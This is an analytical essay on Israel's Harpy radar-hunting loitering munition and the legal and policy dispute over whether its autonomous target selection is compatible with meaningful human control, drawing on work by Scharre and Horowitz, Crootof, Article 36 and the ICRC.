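# The Harpy loitering munition and the dispute over meaningful human control

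## How Harpy works and what its operator decides

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. It is small, delta-winged and propeller-driven, carries its warhead in its body, and is designed to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there until its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches one in its memory, and then it dives into the source. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), first tested Harpy in 1989 and still sells it. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

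Harpy, an old radar-killing munition, is at the centre of a dispute about autonomous weapon systems, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once activated. Some analysts and officials cite it as proof that armed forces have long accepted a narrow kind of lethal autonomy. Article 36 (a British organisation that works on weapons law), the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign answer that people keep real control over such a weapon only through limits on what it may strike, for how long and over what area, and that newer weapons loosen those limits. Both sides return to Harpy because it fits the definition so well. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, found that Harpy was the only loitering munition then in service. It identified just one other fully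 autonomous weapon in use, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo. By 2023, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) described 24 loitering munitions. Its companion study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Watts and Bode, 2023), observes that makers advertise most of the newer ones as requiring a person to authorise each strike.

### Why IAI built it, and who bought it

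Surface-to-air missile batteries find aircraft by radar, but a radar reveals its own position whenever it transmits. Crews therefore learned to transmit for only a few seconds at a time, so that, as StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) explains, an aircraft carrying a radar-homing missile could not fix the position in time to fire. According to Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, which quotes company officials, IAI already made missiles that needed no guidance after launch, but it lacked a weapon for operators who were not certain where their targets were. Harpy met that need because it was already in the air when the radar came on.

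IAI reportedly based Harpy on designs for an earlier loitering drone, the ARD-10, which it bought from the South African firm Kentron. Harpy carries a high-explosive warhead, commonly put at 32 kilograms, in an airframe that weighs 135 kilograms according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. Each truck holds 18 Harpies in sealed canisters, and a battery of three trucks can launch 54 in one coordinated attack. The catalogue by Watts and Bode lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users, and their companion study adds Chile as a suspected buyer. China's purchase later caused a quarrel between Israel and the United States.

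### One mission, from programming to impact

People make nearly all their decisions about a Harpy strike on the ground. In the battery's control centre, the crew sets the route's waypoints and the area to patrol, and plans the strike either as a standalone mission or around the flights of other aircraft. The weapon also carries a library of hostile emitters, which is its target profile: the set of sensor readings, here radar signals of certain kinds, that triggers a strike. Just before launch, the crew tests the seeker against a radar simulator. At this stage they may know from intelligence reports only that the enemy has radars of a certain type somewhere in a district. Bode and Watts quote an industry description of the weapon as hitting "targets that you know are there, but not exactly where". The crew can still change the route, the area, the number of weapons and the time, or cancel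 the mission.

A rocket then launches the aircraft from its canister, the wings unfold, and a piston engine takes over. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help, gives Harpy a ceiling of 15,000 feet. The aircraft flies itself along the waypoints to the patrol area. In the fire-and-forget version that Defense Update describes, the operator's part ends at launch, and the crew can no longer change the route they drew.

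Bode and Watts report that in the early 2000s IAI developed a datalink for Harpy so that a remote operator could designate the target. With such a link, the operator has much more to decide. They could not verify when, if ever, armed forces fly the weapon in its autonomous mode. The rest of this section therefore describes the mission as IAI advertises it, though a particular air force may run it differently.

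Over the patrol area, the seeker continuously searches for radar signals along the flight path and to either side. It is a passive receiver, so it cannot detect a radar that is not transmitting. The operator does not know which radars, if any, are transmitting. When the seeker picks up a signal, the software compares it with the library and ranks it as a threat, and if the match holds, the aircraft attacks. A particular radar becomes the target only at this point, and no person takes part in the selection. The match establishes that a transmitter of a listed type is switched on but gives no information about who is near it.

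Harpy dives almost vertically because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead. According to Defense Update, the warhead explodes just above the target to do the most damage to the antenna and "surrounding facilities". The crew who launched the weapon cannot call it back, but Harpy can break off the dive and resume its patrol if the radar stops transmitting before impact. This feature saves the munition for another target. Any protection it gives bystanders is incidental and depends on the enemy crew switching off the radar in time.

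If no listed radar transmits during the flight, the aircraft destroys itself over an area the crew chose beforehand. It has no landing gear or parachute because IAI judged that either would add weight and cost.

### The comparison with HARM

The American high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM), carried under the wing of a fighter, does the same job as Harpy, and its sensor works on the same principle. Air Combat Command's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022), a fact sheet, describes a passive receiver in the nose that homes on enemy radar emissions. According to another fact sheet, the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM*, the missile can "detect, attack and destroy a target with minimum aircrew input", a description that would also fit Harpy. Yet Scharre and Horowitz class Harpy as an autonomous weapon and HARM as an ordinary homing missile. They support the distinction by dividing a weapon's range by its top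 speed, which gives the time it spends in the air at that speed.

The flight-time estimates divide range by speed. For HARM, 90 kilometres at 1,200 kilometres per hour gives four and a half minutes. For Harpy, 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres per hour gives 2.7 hours. The Harpy estimate is "at least" 2.7 hours because an aircraft that flies below its top speed to save fuel stays up longer. But other sources give Harpy a range of 200 kilometres, which would reduce the result to 65 minutes.

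| Weapon and assumption | Distance | Speed | Time in the air | Multiple of HARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 90 km | 1,200 km/h | 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy, shorter range | 200 km | 185 km/h | 65 minutes | 14 |
| Harpy, longer range | 500 km | 185 km/h | 2.7 hours | 36 |
| Harpy, advertised endurance | – | – | up to 9 hours | 120 |

IAI's brochure advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" but gives no number for either. The nine-hour figure comes from *HARPY*, a product page on the site of Palladyne AI, IAI's American partner. Secondary sources disagree about what the 200-kilometre figure measures. Vayu Aerospace calls it a flight range. Bode and Watts, citing IAI, call it a communication range, though their own catalogue lists it simply as "range". Communication range is more likely, because an aircraft that took nine hours to cover 200 kilometres would average 22 kilometres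 per hour, far too slow for a fixed-wing aircraft of this weight to stay up. The Aviationist also gives about 200 kilometres as the datalink range of Harop, a camera-guided sister weapon that shares Harpy's ground station. The figure therefore probably measures how far from its base the weapon can work with a link, and is little guide to how long it can fly.

Some of the variation in these figures must come from mixing versions. StrategyPage attributes the nine hours to the newer Harpy NG, and The Aviationist gives a top speed of 225 knots, or 417 kilometres per hour, more than double the speed that Scharre and Horowitz used. But their point holds even with the least favourable pairing of speed and range. At 417 kilometres per hour over 200 kilometres, Harpy would be in the air for 29 minutes, more than six times as long as HARM.

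### From "this radar" to "any such radar here"

Scharre and Horowitz argue that a longer flight matters, even if the sensor is no more capable, because it changes what a weapon is useful for. A HARM launched without a known target would almost certainly be wasted, because it flies for only a few minutes and cannot search a wide area. To use it effectively, the pilot must already have found a radar and decided to destroy that one. The missile's limited fuel makes a rule to this effect unnecessary. The first homing torpedo, the German Zaunkönig of the Second World War, was limited in the same way. It listened for propellers once it had run 400 metres, but submarine crews found a ship before firing it rather than firing into the open sea in the hope that one would turn up.

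Harpy can search for hours, and it is designed so that its crew can launch it without a particular radar in mind. The crew decides that any radar of the listed kinds that transmits in a given area during a given period should be destroyed. Which radar Harpy attacks depends on which one is switched on. A HARM pilot acts on information that is minutes old when the missile lands, whereas a Harpy crew's information may be several hours old by the time it strikes.

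The combination of a long flight, a live seeker and a wide search area takes the choice of the individual target away from the human. Flight time alone does not do this, since some cruise missiles also fly for hours but towards a point that a person has picked.

Writers on the subject usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". A person is in the loop if he or she chooses each target, on the loop if the weapon selects targets while the person supervises and can stop it, and out of the loop if the person can neither choose targets nor stop the weapon after launch. HARM has a human in the loop, even though the missile guides itself to impact, because the pilot chose the radar. Harpy in its advertised mode has the human out of the loop. Writers do not always use the labels this way. Bode and Watts, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, put a person who approves targets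 proposed by the machine "on" the loop, but under the definitions above that person would be in it.

Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people conflate under the word autonomy: the machine's relationship to its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs. A landmine is very simple, yet no human is in the loop when it goes off. Harpy compares a signal with a stored list, which was simple computing even in 1989. Scharre and Horowitz's formal definition of an autonomous weapon system therefore depends on whether "a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged", regardless of how intelligent the machine is. They avoided applying the word "decision" to the weapon's actions because it could raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will.

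### What "meaningful human control" asks for

The phrase "meaningful human control", which critics of such weapons rely on, comes from Article 36's briefing *Killer Robots* of April 2013. The British government had assured parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had said that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 concluded that "human control" by itself promised very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It considered this "clearly not sufficient" and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with people keeping real and informed control over each use of force. Exactly what that requires has been disputed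 ever since.

The briefing lists three minimum requirements. Those who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why any specific object has been identified as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people responsible must be accountable for the outcome. Harpy's crew plainly meet the second requirement, since someone launches the munition, and there seems to be no obstacle in principle to holding that person accountable. The first requirement is the difficult one. The crew can explain why radars of a certain kind are on the target list, but they cannot explain why a particular radar, near particular buildings, is about to be hit, because they do not know that it is.

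It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several target objects, but holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require fresh and timely consideration. Each Harpy strikes at most once, but a full battery can launch 54 of them to patrol the same district for hours under a single plan. The 2013 text gives no rule for deciding whether that is one attack or as many as 54.

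## The argument that Harpy shows autonomy is already accepted

Article 36 left open what makes control meaningful, and sceptics of its standard responded by pointing to weapons already in service. Israel has had Harpy for more than thirty years, they reason, and other governments have bought it without anyone complaining that it finds its own targets. States must therefore already accept some loss of human control over individual strikes. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

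1. Harpy is an autonomous weapon system.
2. Armed forces have used it for decades.
3. Other states have not objected to its autonomy.
4. Long use without objection amounts to acceptance.

People draw three conclusions from this. One is that autonomous weapons exist, so a ban would affect weapons in service as well as hypothetical ones. Another is that a workable standard of human control must not outlaw them. The strongest is that existing law already covers them and states need no new rules.

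The claim that such weapons exist requires only that Harpy is autonomous and is in someone's arsenal, whether or not anyone objected. The claim about a workable standard requires all four premises and the further assumption that a standard must fit what states have accepted. Even if all of these are true, states may still need new rules, because they sometimes forbid what they used to accept. Armies laid anti-personnel landmines for most of the twentieth century before more than a hundred states signed a treaty banning them in 1997.

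### Who draws which conclusion

Crootof (2015) made the fullest case from existing weapons in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a law review article. She defined an autonomous weapon system as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets". Harpy meets this definition, as do shipboard guns that shoot down missiles and the sentry guns on South Korea's northern border. She argued that armed forces were using such weapons lawfully and "with little to no critique", so autonomous weapons as a class could not be inherently unlawful. She also thought a ban would probably fail. Of eight qualities that seem to help weapons bans succeed, she found that only the engagement of civil society clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She nonetheless ended the article by calling for international regulation "now".

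A single lawful use is enough to refute the claim that a type of weapon is unlawful in every use. A Harpy strike on a military radar on an uninhabited ridge would probably be lawful, even if every government had protested. Crootof instead infers lawfulness from the absence of criticism, which is a weaker argument because governments keep quiet about each other's weapons for many reasons.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, comes closer to the strongest conclusion, arguing that the law does not require human judgment in the choice of targets. He notes that states have not acknowledged such a requirement in their talks on autonomous weapons, held since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). His first example is the newer Harpy model, the Harpy NG. But his thesis concerns the law as it stood in 2020 and leaves open whether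 states should add to it.

Several governments have argued that existing law is adequate. The British delegation told the CCW in 2019, in a statement that Jensen quotes, that it had seen no "clearly articulated empirical evidence" to the contrary. Israel has taken a similar line. The American position is harder to establish from the sentence that *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes. In 2020 the United States wrote that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Those words come from the first of eleven guiding principles that the CCW states, including those that want a new treaty, adopted by consensus in 2019. Hardly anyone disputes that the law applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether it is enough. None of these governments' positions depends on Harpy, and none of these writers argues from Harpy alone that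 states need no new rules.

### What a workable standard must allow

Harpy in its advertised mode meets none of the "minimum necessary standards" for meaningful human control that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in May 2014. The committee, an association of academics that Noel Sharkey helped to found, presented them to the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Under these standards, commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must notice and respond to any changes since the planning. Someone must take an active part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, its military significance and the likely harm to others. There must also be a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

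Horowitz and Scharre (2015) objected in their primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, that these standards would outlaw far more than Harpy. Since at least the catapult, people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area and with weapons they could not recall after launch. They thought a definition that ruled out weapons "used without controversy" would be impractical and that states would be unlikely to adopt it. Crootof objected to the committee's list on much the same grounds, although she adopted its idea that an operator needs sufficient time to evaluate a target.

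The objection is strong against the demand for full awareness, which hardly any commander has ever had, but weaker against the demand for a means to abort. A thrown rock lands within seconds, roughly where it was aimed, and a cruise missile flies to a chosen point. Neither is a precedent for Harpy, which searches for hours for a target that nobody has picked. States could require a means to abort only for weapons that search for a long time, which would keep catapults legal.

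In place of the committee's list, Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, so that people control its use effectively.

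To show what the word "informed" excludes, they describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences.

A Harpy crew consciously decides to launch, and an air force can test the weapon and train its crews. Whether the crew has enough information depends on the mission. They can judge before launch that any strike will be lawful if they know that every radar of the listed types in the patrol area stands on an isolated military site, but not if one of those radars may be parked beside a hospital.

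The argument also depends on the purpose of the standard. Horowitz and Scharre explain that some people treat meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. On that view, a lawful Harpy strike involves enough human control. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal. Lawful use of Harpy would then not show that it meets this requirement. Horowitz and Scharre do not take a side in their primer.

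The paper's best-known remark about long acceptance is not about Harpy either, but about automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. These had existed for decades "without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness". At least 30 countries have them, and a person supervises the system and can turn it off. In the earlier paper, Scharre and Horowitz classed Harpy and the torpedo-releasing mine as "isolated exceptions". They also warned there that rules which catch weapons "used widely for decades" almost certainly miss what is new about autonomy, but Harpy, with five or six known or suspected buyers, is hardly in wide use. A standard that allowed the supervised defences and excluded Harpy would satisfy most of what they asked for.

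The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post by the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari, reaches the conclusion about a workable standard through a different argument. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit fits that classification. With Harpy, people do the legal classification in advance, when they decide that active hostile radars are military objectives and set how close a match must be. The weapon performs the other three tasks over the patrol area. No one can confirm a particular radar before launch because the weapon has not yet found one. A rule that reserved every legal determination for humans would therefore make all autonomous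 weapons unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor the states now drafting a text intend.

This argument does not depend on how often anyone has used Harpy or who kept quiet about it. But it assumes that some autonomous weapons should remain lawful, and he acknowledges that a few commentators would give them all up. He also accepts that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. One of his remedies is a weapon that breaks off whenever an attack would endanger civilians or civilian property. Harpy, as advertised, breaks off only when the radar stops transmitting. To meet his condition, its crew would have to find a patrol area where an attack could not endanger civilians or their property.

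### Harpy's record in use

The premise that armed forces have used Harpy for decades is true if "used" means bought, stored and trained with. It is much less certain that they have used its autonomy. Crootof classifies weapons by what they can do and compares them with a Roomba robot vacuum, which is still an autonomous robot if its owner only ever sets it to clean one spot. This definition is reasonable, but it means that an autonomous weapon can be in service for thirty years while a person approves every target. The absence of protest would then be no evidence that anyone accepts the autonomous mode.

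Harpy's combat record does little to settle the matter. The well-documented strikes by IAI's loitering munitions, such as Azerbaijan's in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, used the camera-guided Harop. The most specific reports about Harpy come from the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May the Indian government announced that its forces had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore. Some Indian news outlets credited Harpy, but the government did not name the weapon, and Pakistan's military identified the drones it shot down as Harops. India owns both, and their names are easy to confuse. Even if the Indian reports are right, they do not establish whether an operator approved the targets.

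IAI's own accounts conflict. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports a June 2015 email in which the company's communications office told him that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes". It added that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. Yet IAI's promotional material declared that Harpy "operates autonomously, detecting, engaging and destroying emitting enemy radar". The company had reason to emphasise Harpy's autonomy to buyers and to play it down to a researcher while campaigners were demanding a ban. If the email was accurate, the precedent largely does not exist. If the promotional material was accurate, IAI was unwilling to defend the weapon's autonomy when asked, which would be surprising if that autonomy were already accepted.

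Bode and Watts cite the ICRC for their doubt about whether armed forces have used Harpy's autonomous mode. But the ICRC (2021) expresses no such doubt where its position paper on autonomous weapons discusses loitering munitions. It lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars and possibly vehicles" among the autonomous weapons "already in use for specific tasks in narrowly defined circumstances", and the "possibly" applies only to the vehicles. Still, the ICRC names no weapon, country or war there, and a munition that has an autonomous mode can hit a radar with that mode switched off. The passage is good evidence that a well-informed organisation believed in 2021 that such weapons were in use, but it cannot establish how anyone has used Harpy.

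### What governments objected to, and when

The United States did object strongly to China's Harpys, because it worried about the military balance around Taiwan, where they could threaten Taiwanese and perhaps American radars. China had bought the weapon from Israel in the 1990s, and in 2004 it sent some of its Harpys, or parts of them, back for work that Israel described as maintenance and the United States regarded as an upgrade. The United States pressed Israel not to return them with improvements. It also suspended some military cooperation, including on the fighter that became the F-35, until the two governments reached an understanding on Israeli arms exports in August 2005.

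American officials knew the weapon well and were looking for reasons to keep it out of Chinese hands, yet they did not object to the missing human operator. This gives proponents some support, but the officials already had a much more pressing objection. A dispute over who should own a weapon is poor evidence of what either side thought about the legality of its targeting, particularly when no diplomatic forum had yet taken up the subject.

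Harpy did draw criticism once people began to discuss it. Saxon notes that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, singled it out in a 2013 report as a robotic weapon in use with a degree of autonomy and lethality. The report also called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. Heyns was an independent expert, however, so his criticism does not count as a state's objection.

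In 2015, Crootof found a "nearly universal consensus" among supporters and opponents of a ban that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This is another problem for the argument from silence, because a government that believes there are no such weapons does not accept them by saying nothing. One could reply that governments knew what Harpy did, whatever they called it, because IAI advertised it openly. This is fair for the buyers and their rivals, but less convincing for the many states that had no reason to study an anti-radar drone.

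### Practice, acceptance and the best reply

Silence can also have limited legal weight. A rule of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time may be evidence of this acceptance, provided that states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

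Harpy does badly on these tests. There is little state practice, and states have abandoned parts of it. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the United States had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. It developed two more loitering weapons, against tanks and radars, but deployed neither. It also retired its torpedo-releasing mines, though Russia and China kept theirs. Outsiders can rarely tell which mode a Harpy was in when it struck, so they are in no position to react to its autonomous mode. A state that loses a radar will in any case protest about the attack rather than the software. Any silence had ended by 2018, when, as Shany and Shereshevsky record, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of such weapons.

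The proponents' best reply is that they don't need a custom in their favour, because states may generally do what no rule of international law forbids. Anyone who claims that the law already requires a person to choose each target must show where that rule comes from, and every government that buys a weapon like Harpy makes it harder to show that states believe such a rule exists. This is in effect Jensen's position, and some supporters of the requirement concede much of it. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want meaningful human control to be law, call it a "new and potentially revolutionary legal requirement". They find some basis for it in the general principles of humanitarian law and more in human rights law.

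The reply is persuasive against the claim that existing law already forbids Harpy because no person picks its target. It is not persuasive against a proposal for a new treaty, which may be meant to prohibit what was lawful before. Shany and Shereshevsky's main reason for wanting the requirement would apply even to a Harpy that broke no existing rule. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Once a Harpy without a datalink is in the air, nobody can choose to spare the crew of the radar it finds.

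Any precedent is also limited by the circumstances in which it arose. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the working paper behind the Lieber Institute post, lists Harpy among existing automated weapons. He writes that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly in places with few civilians and against military objectives by nature, which are objects such as missiles and warplanes that are inherently military. He expects artificial intelligence and better sensors to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. States that tolerated Harpy under the earlier conditions have not thereby agreed to weapons that attack other kinds of targets or operate where there are many civilians.

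## The argument that limits on target, time and area keep control meaningful

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, reissued that December) argues that states should turn the circumstances Sari describes, military targets and few civilians, into binding conditions.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

Humanitarian law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, a duty they cannot pass to software. Because no person intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, the user must make this judgement beforehand, without knowing what will trigger a strike. According to the ICRC, the judgement has to cover every possible strike on anything that might match the target profile, anywhere in the area, at any moment while the weapon is active. It must also allow for changes the user could reasonably foresee.

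A crew could judge the possible outcomes of activating a weapon that guards a fenced compound for ten minutes, but nobody could do so for one that hunts several kinds of vehicle across a province for a week. The ICRC concludes that users can make this judgement only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. If they activate a weapon without knowing what might trigger it besides the intended target, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore already illegal.

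The ICRC treats each object that the weapon selects and strikes as a separate attack, but considers all of these attacks to begin when the weapon is activated, while acknowledging that lawyers disagree. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, gives the reason that anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from activation onwards, even if the sensors have not yet found it. This offers an answer to the question Article 36 left open in 2013. On this view, a battery that launches 54 Harpies has begun up to 54 attacks, and its crew must have judged all of them before they lose the ability to intervene.

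The crew must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The ICRC gives an example that closely fits Harpy, although it never names the weapon. In the example, an attacker sends loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system. When judging each strike, the attacker may count how much destroying that radar contributes to the whole operation. The ICRC evidently thinks such an attack can be lawful.

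### What each limit does

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as warships. A warship remains a military objective throughout, but an object that is one only because of its location, purpose or use can lose that status before the weapon arrives. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers, for example, may be back in civilian hands by then. Military objectives by nature are also easier for sensors to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match a submarine's sonar signature, but a refugee's truck may look exactly like a soldier's.

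A limit on targets works only as well as the target profile that implements it. Article 36's discussion paper *Target Profiles* (August 2019) points out that a profile always captures some things its designers did not intend. For example, an anti-vehicle mine may explode under any weight above 150 kilograms, but researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down harder than that. Article 36 would require commanders to know both what a weapon is meant to hit and what else might trigger it.

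Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains limits on time and area with the example of an artillery shell that searches a small area for the heat of vehicle engines and strikes the first match. The commander sets the search area shortly before firing, and the search is brief, so he or she can be expected to know whether a tractor or a school bus is there. A larger area contains more that the commander has to know about, and a longer search leaves more time for that information to go out of date. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) adds that the limits can compensate for one another, so that a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter time. However, somebody still has to find out what is in the area, even if it is small.

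If a target profile sometimes matches the wrong object, each further strike is another chance of error. The ICRC would cap the number of targets a weapon can engage.

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Limiting the type of target is not enough to protect civilians, since a weapon can hit the right radar and still kill people nearby. Forces can meet the ICRC's condition on the high seas away from shipping lanes, or inside a fence that keeps civilians out.

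A person who watches the weapon and can switch it off is able to respond to unforeseen changes. In 2021 the ICRC called for effective supervision and timely intervention. The 2025 paper calls for both "to the maximum extent feasible" and requires the weapon to destroy or disable itself where they are not feasible.

Boulanin and colleagues warn against relying on supervision alone, because people who only monitor a machine lose concentration and skill. They cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. If each Harpy counts as one vehicle with one payload, a single Harpy would need three people and a full battery would need 109. The formula may not suit munitions that fly themselves, but it suggests that supervision quickly becomes impractical when many weapons are in the air.

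Neither Article 36 nor the ICRC would accept Sari's remedy, a weapon that breaks off its attack when civilians are in danger, as a substitute for these limits. Article 36 objects that such a weapon would spare only people and objects whose appearance matched a stored description, whereas the law presumes them to be civilian in case of doubt. Article 36 would also forbid commanders to count on the feature when they estimate civilian harm. The ICRC holds that technical safeguards alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

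### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the limits combine. All its figures are invented, and none describes Harpy or a real place. Suppose that a weapon homes in on a certain kind of radar signal, and that a few civilian transmitters send out something similar enough to trigger it. When the weapon is launched, each 1,000 square kilometres contains 0.02 of these transmitters on average, and another 0.01 arrive every hour. The crew must then rule out this many:

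unintended emitters = (area ÷ 1,000 km²) × (number present per 1,000 km² + arrivals per hour × hours)

| Limits applied | Area | Time | Unintended emitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 km² | 2.7 hours | 0.094 |
| Shorter time | 2,000 km² | 1 hour | 0.060 |
| Smaller area | 500 km² | 2.7 hours | 0.024 |
| Both | 500 km² | 1 hour | 0.015 |
| Both, with a profile that halves both rates | 500 km² | 1 hour | 0.0075 |

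The crew should expect one unintended emitter in about every 11 missions without limits, and one in about every 133 with all three. The smaller area helps more than the shorter time because it removes both transmitters present at the start and those that appear later, whereas a shorter search removes only the later ones.

Reconnaissance has the opposite effect. If the crew found and avoided every transmitter present at launch, the first figure would fall from 0.094 to 0.054. The remaining 0.054 comes entirely from transmitters that arrive later, which no search before launch can find. Only a shorter mission, a smaller area, a narrower target profile or a supervisor can deal with them.

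The formula counts objects that might wrongly trigger the weapon, but not bystanders. An enemy radar beside a block of flats adds nothing to the total, although striking it could kill more people than striking a lone civilian transmitter.

### Where the three organisations differ

The ICRC bases the limits mainly on the existing law on attacks, and also on ethical concerns. It also proposes bans on weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on weapons that target people directly. Its proposed rules do not include a general duty of meaningful human control.

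That duty is central to Article 36's position. Its 2013 requirements of information, action and accountability apply to the people who plan and launch an attack, and limits on the weapon matter chiefly because they make adequate information possible. Its later proposals are more flexible than the ICRC's. They would require commanders to set an area and duration that let them meet their legal obligations, and Article 36 considers numerical caps on strikes "perhaps inevitably arbitrary". The ICRC would prohibit, for example, a weapon that hunts requisitioned civilian trucks across a desert with no other traffic, since the trucks are military objectives only because of how they are used. Article 36's rules might permit it, because the area contains no trucks in civilian use that the weapon could mistake for them.

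Stop Killer Robots began as a campaign for a ban. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) described the campaign's aim as a treaty to prohibit the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. By 2019 the campaign was proposing a treaty with a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that target people or that cannot be used with such control, and regulate the rest. This is unsurprisingly close to the position of Article 36, which helped to found the campaign. One of Article 36's staff told the UK Parliament, "I currently co-ordinate Stop Killer Robots".

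The campaign's research project uses the same variables as the other two organisations. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) identifies larger areas, longer operation and more types of target as trends that may call for regulation. It describes ten weapons but does not claim that all of them are autonomous. But the campaign also objects to machines that reduce people to sensor data. This objection is more fundamental than the ICRC's legal argument, and no limit on time or area would answer it. It applies less directly to Harpy, which looks for radars, although people may be operating them.

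### Harpy against each limit

Of the three limits, Harpy best satisfies the one on target type. The ICRC lists military radars among military objectives by nature, and each Harpy can strike only once. But Harpy identifies targets by matching radar signals to a library, so its compliance depends on which signals the library contains and how distinctive they are. Radars that guide missiles have few civilian counterparts, but a navigation radar may be much the same on a warship and a merchant ship, and some long-range radars serve both an air force and civilian air traffic. The descriptions of Harpy by IAI and Defense Update do not establish how often it would mistake a civilian radar for a listed one. To find out, a buyer would need test results for the library it intended to use.

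Since the seeker cannot detect civilians beside a radar, the crew must make sure none are there before launch or monitor the area in some other way.

Whether Harpy meets limits on time and area depends on how the crew uses it. Harpy is mobile and can search for hours, which counts against it. However, Article 36 distinguishes the distance a weapon can fly from the area in which it can select targets. A Harpy that flies 200 kilometres along a fixed route and searches only a small valley at the end might satisfy a limit on area. The crew can also plan a shorter mission. None of the three organisations proposes a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so Harpy's advertised endurance alone does not show that it breaks their rules.

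The condition that no civilians be present would restrict Harpy far more. A patrol area of 2,000 square kilometres is about 45 kilometres square, and few areas that large outside deserts and open sea contain no civilians or civilian objects. If the condition applied only to the surroundings of each possible target, the crew would have to know where those targets might be, and armed forces buy Harpy largely because they often don't. Known, isolated radar sites would again be the exception.

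Even the British doctrine note that Article 36 criticised in 2013 recognised that surroundings matter. The Ministry of Defence thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places, and cited data from ALARM, a British anti-radar missile. It expected this to help little on long missions over cities and coasts.

Harpy in its advertised mode does worst on supervision, since the crew cannot call it back. It destroys itself if its search is unsuccessful, which might satisfy the ICRC's exception, but only if supervision was not feasible. IAI reportedly developed a datalink for Harpy two decades ago. Kayser reports that its smaller successor, the Mini Harpy, sends video to an operator who can stop the attack until the last moment, although IAI also advertises a fully autonomous option. These links make it hard to argue that nobody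 can supervise a radar-hunting munition. An air force could reply that an enemy with good air defences will probably jam the link, and that autonomy is most useful in those conditions.

The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require an attacker to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm. On that view, an air force that owns both Harpy and the camera-guided Harop would need a good reason to send Harpy into an inhabited area.

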